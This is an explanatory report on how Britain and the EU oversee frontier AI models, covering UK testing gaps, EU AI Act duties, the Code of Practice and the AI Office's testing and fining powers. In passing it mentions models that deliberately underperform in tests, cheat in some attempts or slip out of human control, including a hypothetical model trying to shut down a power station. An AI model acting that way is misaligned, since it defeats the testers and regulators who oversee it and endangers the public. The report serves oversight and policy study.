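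The institute describes the paper as expert help for an industry-wide effort and states that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements". It hopes the practices could later inform formal technical standards. This route to an obligation is slow because developers first have to try a practice and agree that it works, and a standards body then has to write it down before a law or contract can refer to it. However, it allows engineers to correct a poor recommendation before it becomes compulsory.

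### What British law leaves out

Britain regulates AI mainly at the point of use. In April 2026 a parliamentarian asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities. Narayan replied that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated when they are used, and that the institute's role was to build evidence for government decisions. Under this approach, an employer that uses AI to sort job applications must obey equality law, but the company that built the underlying model has no duty to let the government test it first.

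At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Three of them, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. None of the three can refuse a new AI product or require its maker to seek approval. In September the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* concluded that regulators in general cannot test a system before release or stop a release that poses unacceptable risks.

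The government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, which could have made pre-release testing compulsory. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told a committee that the consultation was running late and that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness feared that such a narrow law would do little about systems already in use, such as ChatGPT.

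In January 2026 a peer complained that the policy had stalled, although the government had meant to introduce it in that parliamentary session, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). The peer objected partly on commercial grounds, because companies had to prepare for rules that might be strict without knowing what they would contain. The session ended without the law.

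Ministers have since not ruled out compulsory testing. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan said in August, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, that he would look at it if regulation seemed likely to help, but that he did not want to obsess over "the mechanism". In September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face and what rules existed for reporting such incidents. Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

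In October 2026 the government pledged more testing but did not pledge to make it mandatory. The Treasury announced an extra £120 million for testing and technical standards, and Narayan said he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models. But he acknowledged that a country that depends on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

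### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which Parliament carried over from the previous session, is meant to strengthen the protection of essential services and the computer systems behind them. In Commons questions on 20 May 2026, an MP asked whether the government would change the bill in response to AI models that find software vulnerabilities.

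Two months later, parliamentarians complained that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). According to written evidence published by UK Parliament, operators are equipping critical national infrastructure with autonomous systems that learn and adapt, and the bill does not deal adequately with the unusual ways these systems fail.

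The bill was still not law in mid-October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) called the bill's protections proposals and said the committee would assess them against evidence about safety testing and incident reporting. An amendment on AI in power stations or hospitals could make those services safer, but it would not by itself give the institute access to a new model, because a duty on a power station's operator does not bind the company that trained the model.

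### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's inquiry began on 13 October 2026 with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. MPs put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned the institute and senior officials. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), was published on 18 November and names ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

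| Gap | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| 1. Acceptable harms and risk thresholds | No agreed limit tells a developer or minister which test result calls for action |
| 2. Legal powers of access to models | The institute can test only what developers agree to share |
| 3. Independent checks of safety claims | Companies judge whether their own models are safe enough |
| 4. Controls on training, internal use and containment | A model can cause harm before its release |
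| 5. Safety evidence before release | A developer can release a high-risk model without an independently examined safety assessment |
| 6. Compulsory incident reporting | The government may not learn of accidents and near misses |
| 7. Power to restrict or halt deployment | A worrying result does not allow anyone in government to stop a release |
| 8. Safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can reliably recall a model that many people have copied |
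| 9. Liability and redress | People harmed by AI may struggle to establish who is responsible |
| 10. Protection for whistleblowers | Staff who know of a danger may risk money or legal action by speaking |

The first gap affects most of the others. Even if a law forced developers to hand over their models, the test results would not settle whether a release should go ahead until somebody had decided how much risk was acceptable. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), explains that this decision is difficult because experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

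The evidence for gaps in testing is fairly strong. According to a summary by SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to the models. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. These people chose to leave, so their accounts may not represent the whole workforce, but the evidence that evaluators have no legal right to test does not depend on those accounts.

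The committee also makes the economic argument that businesses and the public will adopt AI more readily if they trust it. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure is the upper end of a range and covers the benefits of AI as a whole, not the growth that safety rules would add or prevent.

### Ministers, testers and a regulator

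In the next parliamentary session, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill that would separate three roles. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. The institute would give them technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the resulting requirements.

The regulator could demand independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training or testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

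If testers found that an unreleased model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, the institute today would tell the developer and advise ministers, and the developer would decide what to do. Under the committee's plan, the regulator could compare the finding with a limit ministers had already set and delay the release until the developer had reduced the risk.

*Guardrails for growth* calls for a regulator, as well as a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Each of these has limits on its own. For instance, a British regulator could do little about an open-weight model that a Chinese company had already published, but criminal penalties could at least apply to people in Britain who used it to cause harm.

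### The argument over powers

The committee and the government both value the institute as a technical body, but they disagree about whether another body should be able to compel developers.

One reason to keep the institute out of enforcement is that a company might be less willing to let testers switch off its filters if those testers could use what they learned to fine it or block a product. Leaving enforcement to a separate regulator would reduce this problem only if the law also specified what the institute may pass on. If the institute passed on every private finding, developers would have as much reason to be guarded with the institute as with the regulator.

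The government's main argument against a legal requirement to allow testing is that Britain could lose access to advanced models from the United States and China. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made this argument on 6 December 2026, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He thought a country with rules and "no one to regulate" would be as badly off as one with plenty of companies and no rules. He favoured preparedness, work with partners and stronger British AI companies.

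His concern is reasonable, since the leading developers are outside Britain's legal reach and might delay a British release or withhold a model. But voluntary access has already failed at least once, without a British testing law to provoke it. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, and press reports said the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers. The episode weakens the claim that a voluntary system protects access, but it also suggests that a British law might not secure access if the US government objected. The EU gained compulsory powers in August 2026, and its experience will be better evidence than either side's predictions.

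Third, the institute can publish results within days and change its methods within weeks, while Parliament can take more than a year to pass a law. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the AI minister said the policy was to build public expertise first and then regulate quickly where things go wrong, because fixed rules may not suit AI well. But slow legislation is also a reason to create powers in advance. After a dangerous test result, a regulator that already had the power to delay a release could use it in a few days, without waiting for a new law.

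Other critics object to having a single AI regulator. The Conservative peer Lord Harper said that existing regulators should apply shared principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). The regulators who appeared before the human rights committee also preferred a coordinating body to a single regulator, since each knows its own field. They stressed their lack of money more than their lack of powers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair described as equivalent to a 35% cut.

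These objections apply more strongly to the human rights committee's proposal for a regulator covering every use of AI than to a regulator for the most capable models. Ofcom understands broadcasting and the Information Commissioner's Office understands personal data, but neither specialises in judging whether a model can attack a network or help someone make a weapon. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a single regulator of models could reduce the total burden on business by dealing with some problems once, in the design of the model, instead of separately in each use. He would start by making companies' existing commitments on testing and transparency enforceable.

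By convention, governments reply to select committee reports within two months, so a formal response to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027. Reynolds's interview suggests that the government will resist compulsory testing. He was asked about Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, who had suggested the day before that developers must allow independent tests of their models. Burnham's plan for the G20 includes independent checks and rapid incident reporting, two of the measures the committee wants in British law. The committee also supports an international agreement but insists that ministers should act at home without waiting for one.

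## What must developers test under EU law, and what do they show the AI Office?

EU law requires the developer of a powerful model to test it. The law calls this developer the provider. The provider runs the first tests, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and sends its evidence and reasoning to the AI Office. The office begins its oversight with the provider's findings, but it can also evaluate the model itself.

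### Which models carry systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to GPAI models with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Capability is hard to measure early, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a first sign of it. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.

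Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb: 6 × parameters × training tokens. The parameters are mostly the model's weights. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the model afterwards. Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

The model would be 20% over the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, it would use 9.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, just under the threshold. But the law counts cumulative computation, so training it on another half a trillion tokens later would put it over.

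A company that knows these numbers before training starts can't wait until the model is finished to notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers to give notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. A provider may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and carries no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk.

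The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. This power matters because better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computation.

The threshold may also catch too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the rules, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest it. The Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

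### The four duties in Article 55

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reprints the current law, lists four duties for providers of these models:

- Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
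- Protect the model and the equipment that holds it against cyber attacks.

Providers of open-weight models have no exemption from these duties if their models carry systemic risk.

EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the most consequential change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category defined by how people use AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change Articles 51, 52 or 55, so the threshold, the duty to notify and the four duties above are unchanged.

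The amendments give the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising applications that a provider builds on its own model, such as a chatbot made by the company that trained its model. The amended Act also entitles the office to "adequate resources" without specifying an amount.

### The framework and the four compulsory risks

Article 55 does not specify how many tests a company must run or how good they must be. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail, and providers can voluntarily follow it to show that they meet their duties. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

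A company that signs the Code must first write a framework for assessing and reducing risks. The framework sets out when the company will run quick tests during development, for example each time the amount of training computation doubles, and which safeguards it will add as the model becomes more dangerous. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it.

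The quick tests can lead to a fuller assessment, which is compulsory before release in any case. Every full assessment must cover four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate", which makes it hard to compare different companies' estimates.

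### How good the tests must be

Under the Code, an evaluation needs internal validity (the result is accurate for the test itself), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (others can get the same result). An evaluation can meet one of these requirements well and another poorly. Zero Energy, for example, gave stronger evidence about the simulated network than about real companies.

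The Code also requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities (elicitation) as the attackers in the risk scenario would be. They must give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. If a company plans to sell an agent that can browse the web and run programs, testing it in a plain chat window would not be enough. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately does badly, and must attack its safeguards as a determined user would.

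The people who run the tests need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years of work in the field. They also need computing power, technical details and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. That time has to cover designing or adapting a test, running it and analysing the results, so it would be too short to build a simulation as elaborate as Zero Energy.

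### Tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed

Test scores do not settle whether a release is safe enough, so the company must also define risk tiers. These are measurable levels, based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one of them must be higher than the model has reached. For cyber attacks, a company might set tiers like these:

| Invented tier | What the model can do | Safeguards required |
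|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete apprentice-level hacking tasks | Refuse clearly malicious requests |
| 2 | Complete expert-level tasks | Add filters and monitor accounts |
| 3 | Take over a well-defended simulated network alone | Limit access to vetted customers |

The company has to add a safety margin because its tests may have underestimated the model, the model may improve later, or users may get around the safeguards. In the example, it might apply the tier 3 safeguards once a model takes over the network in one attempt out of ten, without waiting for it to succeed regularly.

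If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it must add protections and reassess the model before going further. It may have to restrict, delay or withdraw the model. The rule covers development and use inside the company as well as release, so it addresses a danger that British MPs found the UK's arrangements did not cover.

However, the Code lets each company decide at what level a risk becomes unacceptable. The company chooses its risk tiers, explains how it will use them and justifies its claim that the result is safe. Two companies could therefore follow the procedure, get the same test score and reach different decisions.

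### Forecasts of the next tier

For each risk with tiers, the company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. If its models have reached tier 2, it might forecast a 25% chance of a tier 3 model by June 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of that year. It may draw on surveys or on estimates made with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions and how uncertain the estimate is. A template framework by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a section for these timelines.

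The forecasts could be among the most useful things the AI Office receives. A regulator that expects a tier 3 model in nine months has time to build a hard test or warn the people who defend networks. It can also check later how accurate the company's forecasts were.

Companies' forecasts could easily be wrong, as the British institute's own forecasts were in 2026. A company knows more about its plans than an outside tester does, but it has a reason to forecast a late date, since an early one may attract the regulator's attention. Forecasts may also go out of date between reviews of the framework. A company must review its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

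### The model report

The company reports on each model to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, but the company must send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead with the release.

In the report, the company describes how it trained the model, how it expects people to use it and what rules the model should follow. It gives all the evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explains how the testers ran and scored each test and how they elicited the model's capabilities. The company must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. Finally, it describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of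 other AI models.

For each relevant evaluation, the company must send the AI Office at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model received and produced. Five examples can reveal a common problem but will usually miss a rare one. If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, there is only about a 5% chance that the five examples include a case of cheating. The company must also send any record that is important for understanding a risk, and the office can ask for more random samples.

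A company must update the report when something seriously weakens its case for safety, such as an incident or a better method of testing. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines that case, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version to customers. For each of its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one in less than a month.

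### Deadlines for serious incidents

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| What the model helped to cause | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

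The reporting period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in the incident. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Signatories must look for incidents in sources such as news and police reports, social media and incident databases, because a company that doesn't look might learn of an incident late. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. For example, if a model tried to shut down a power station and an engineer stopped it, the company might have to update its model report but would not necessarily have to tell the AI Office within two days.

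### Who signed, and what signing changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Meta is the most prominent large provider that did not sign. It announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out (UGGC Avocats, *AI Act*).

Article 55 still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the Code. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the same duties by other adequate means. Christoph notes that, in its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories greater trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and have to give more detail.

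Signing the Code does not give a provider a presumption of compliance, although UGGC Avocats wrote that signatories should benefit from one. Article 55 grants that presumption only to providers that follow a harmonised European standard. Until such a standard exists, providers may rely on the Code. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission must assess whether the Code covers the Act's duties and publish its conclusion.

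### Compliance dialogues and the Signatory Taskforce

The duties for providers took effect in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission says the AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding technical compliance dialogues to improve how providers assess and reduce risks. It expected to continue these dialogues after August 2026 and possibly hold more.

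A dialogue with a provider can resolve a technical question faster than a formal case. If the provider tested its model with too little computing power, for example, the office's experts could tell it to repeat the test. But confidentiality rules protect what providers submit, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a provider improved its test after a dialogue or only explained it at greater length.

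Some companies have published their own accounts of how their work matches the Code. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had published one covering its safety, security and transparency work.

The AI Office also meets the companies together in the Signatory Taskforce, where they discuss how to apply the Code. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the office discussed how information about a model's real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Millions of users may find uses, or ways around a safeguard, that a small team of testers didn't think of.

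The meeting also dealt with "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company judge its model by how much danger it adds to what other models already make possible. If a rival had released a model that helps people attack hospitals, a company could argue that its own equally capable model adds little danger. Taken far enough, that reasoning would let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office said companies may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

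### Do providers mark their own work?

Critics object that a company following all these steps is still largely judging itself. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies still partly define compliance and safety by their own criteria. They choose what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing.

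The Code's main safeguard against this is a requirement that companies have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators must not depend on the company for money or management, and the company must not control their conclusions. They are entitled to adequate access, information, time and resources, though the Code leaves what counts as adequate open to dispute.

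One of the rule's two exceptions lets a company do without outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. To qualify, the new model must not score higher than the earlier one on tests of general ability or of the particular danger, except for small increases that add no material risk. A model that clearly advances the field is unlikely to qualify, so the rule still covers the models that cause most concern.

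The other exception, which could matter more, applies when a company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has acknowledged that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. The shortage may be worst for biological or nuclear risks, where testers need rare expertise and sometimes secret information. A company that uses either exception must justify it in the model report.

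Outside testing continues after release. Companies must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, with an exception for similarly safe models. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of findings by no more than 30 business days. This is a stronger check than a test the company commissions and keeps private, although the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators.

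Even so, outside evaluators only supply evidence. The company defines the tiers, selects the evaluators who test before release and decides whether to go ahead. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reports that the first draft of the Code named the AI Office as a possible tester before release. The final rule refers only to independent external evaluators. The objection therefore applies less to the tests than to the decision that follows them.

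The Code divides responsibility inside the company to make that decision less one-sided. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking the risks. A company can meet this requirement partly by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. That executive still works for the company and may face the same commercial pressure.

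Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, or common list of categories, that would show each company's choices without dictating them. She writes that companies do not have to disclose these choices as decisions. This applies more to what the public sees than to what the AI Office receives, since signatories must justify their tiers to the office and explain how they decided to proceed. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

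The AI Office is therefore the main outside judge of a company's reasoning, and it needs enough experts to question that reasoning. The Code's lead drafters recommended 100 people for the office's AI safety unit, which had a little over 40 by the Commission's count. If a report leaves questions open, the office can now demand answers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

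## When and how can the EU AI Office test a model itself?

The EU AI Office may test a general-purpose AI model when the provider's documents are not enough to determine whether the provider is obeying the law, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Act does not require such a test before release, so a company can launch a model without the office's approval.

Under the Act, the office carries out evaluations, and the European Commission, which it is part of, takes formal decisions such as demanding access or imposing a fine. A separate law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the powers took effect. Providers of models already on the market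 before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, so at first the powers matter most for newer models.

### From a request for information to a test

The office normally starts by asking for documents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents that the Act obliges it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider may have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they send.

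Suppose a company reports that its model failed a set of hacking tasks. The office could ask how many attempts the model had, how many tokens it could use and whether the testers had switched off its safeguards. If the answers are good, the office might not need to test the model itself.

If they do not, the office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds:

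- **Compliance.** The office may test any general-purpose model to check whether the provider meets its obligations, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- **Systemic risk.** The office may investigate risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

The office can investigate systemic risk without first requesting information. It does not strictly need an alert either, because the words "in particular" allow other reasons, such as a serious incident. On either ground, the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the board's consent.

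The office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting information, access or a change to the model. In a dialogue about access, the office would ask how the company tests the model and what safeguards it uses. The dialogue is optional and has no fixed length. It could make a test unnecessary, but a reluctant company could also use it to delay one.

Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to a model but does not make special access a condition of testing. The AI Office could therefore download an open-weight model, or use a public chatbot as any customer would, without the provider's help. It needs the power to compel access mainly for closed models and for versions not released to customers.

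### How the scientific panel raises an alarm

The Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, it has 60 members, most of whom work in academia. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, and on AI that improves itself.

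The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare their interests publicly. No country may have more than three members, and at least four-fifths of members must come from the EU or the associated countries of the European Economic Area.

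A formal warning from the panel is called a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert on the second ground can lead to the model being designated as such. The panel must give its reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider.

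An alert needs a simple majority of all the panel's members, so at least 31 of the 60 must support it. If 25 experts voted in favour, five voted against and 30 did not reply, the alert would fail. The panel's rules of procedure may provide for a silence procedure, which could make a majority easier to reach by counting members who do not object as agreeing.

The panel can also ask the Commission to send a provider a request for information. A third of the members, or 20 people, must support this, and the AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Only the rapporteur (the member in charge of the task) and the colleagues assigned to help, normally two, may see the provider's answers. Most of the experts voting on an alert might therefore have to rely on three people's account of the confidential evidence.

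Once the office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter, so an alert does not guarantee a test. If the office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when that information arrives.

### How deep the access can go

To access a closed model, the Commission adopts an access decision. The decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the deadline. The Act also requires the request to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and to mention the possible fine.

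The implementing regulation lists several kinds of access that the Commission may demand:

| Access | What a tester could do with it |
|---|---|
| Application programming interface (API), a connection for software | Send thousands of requests automatically |
| Source code | Read how the provider's software runs and filters the model |
| Weights | Retrain the model or remove its safeguards |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version and settings customers receive |
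| System state, with the ability to change it | Pause an agent during a task, alter its information and watch what it does next |
| Internal access, up to and beyond what employees have | Use the company's own versions and test tools |

The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. For example, the office would find it hard to justify demanding a model's weights to check a missing document, but easier if it suspected that the model had an ability that did not show up in tests.

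The decision may also set minimum speeds, which can determine whether a test is practical. On a simulation as long as Zero Energy, halving the connection speed could lengthen a single run from under two days to more than three. More generally, providers must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could track its access, but only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the test. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train the model to answer them or block them. A later test with the same questions would then make the model look safer than it was.

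### Who may test on the Commission's behalf

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through the EU's ordinary procurement procedures. It may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. If running an evaluation could affect a member's impartiality in other work for the panel, the Commission must give that other work to someone else.

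When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert carried out for the Commission. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, so an engineer whose consulting contract with an AI company ended eight months ago could still qualify.

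Experts must declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and remain independent throughout the appointment. They must keep what they learn confidential and maintain appropriate security. A provider that doubts an expert's competence or independence may send the Commission a reasoned objection. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert lacks either one, if a change in the expert's circumstances raises serious doubt, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

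### Measures, commitments and emergencies

The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out what the Commission can do about a problem. It may request that a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation;
- reduce a risk, if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

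Although these measures are called "requests", a provider that ignores one risks a fine. A request to reduce a systemic risk explicitly depends on an evaluation, but a request to restrict or withdraw a model only has to meet the general test of being necessary and appropriate. A company therefore cannot be sure that obstructing an evaluation will keep its model on the market.

A case can also end by agreement. During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, in which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law. If the provider breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

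The implementing regulation adds a faster option for emergencies. The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings and without finishing an evaluation. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination.

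### The size of the fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

- It infringed the relevant provisions of the Act.
- It failed to answer a request for documents or information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
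- It failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.
- It failed to give the Commission access to the model for an evaluation.

The same maximum applies to all four. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that fail to supply information or deny access. Article 101 contains no such lower tier, either in its original wording or in the amended Act of July 2026. If it did, a company with something to hide might refuse access and accept a small fine because the test could expose it to a much larger one. A single maximum gives it less reason to refuse.

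The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the fine, and whether the amount is proportionate. It must also take account of commitments the provider made, including those in the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review the fine and cancel, reduce or increase it, so a company that appeals risks a larger fine.

### The provider's right to answer

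Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply may be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of supporting evidence. A provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons.

The provider can also see the Commission's file, but only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential details blacked out. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally read the other documents without redactions, but cannot share the contents with the company. If a rival supplied test data, for example, the provider's outside expert could check the calculations without revealing the rival's secrets to the provider. The Commission does not disclose its internal documents or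 those of the scientific panel.

The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, or from the end of the infringement if it continued. A request for information, a demand for access, an invitation to a dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time while a case is before the Court of Justice. If an infringement ended in June 2027 and the Commission requested information in June 2031, it would have until June 2036 to impose a fine, and further requests could extend this only to June 2037. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, subject to similar interruptions.

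### An invented case, from alert to fine

A hypothetical company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. Its newest model carries systemic risk, and researchers report that it can attack hospital networks. On 1 March 2027, the scientific panel votes for a qualified alert, with 33 members in favour, two more than needed, 12 against and 15 abstaining.

The AI Office has until 15 March to decide what to do. It informs the AI Board, and the Commission sends the company a request for information. The company's answer shows that its testers let the model use only a small number of tokens and left its safeguards on. The model's low score is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve, so the office consults the board and prepares its own test.

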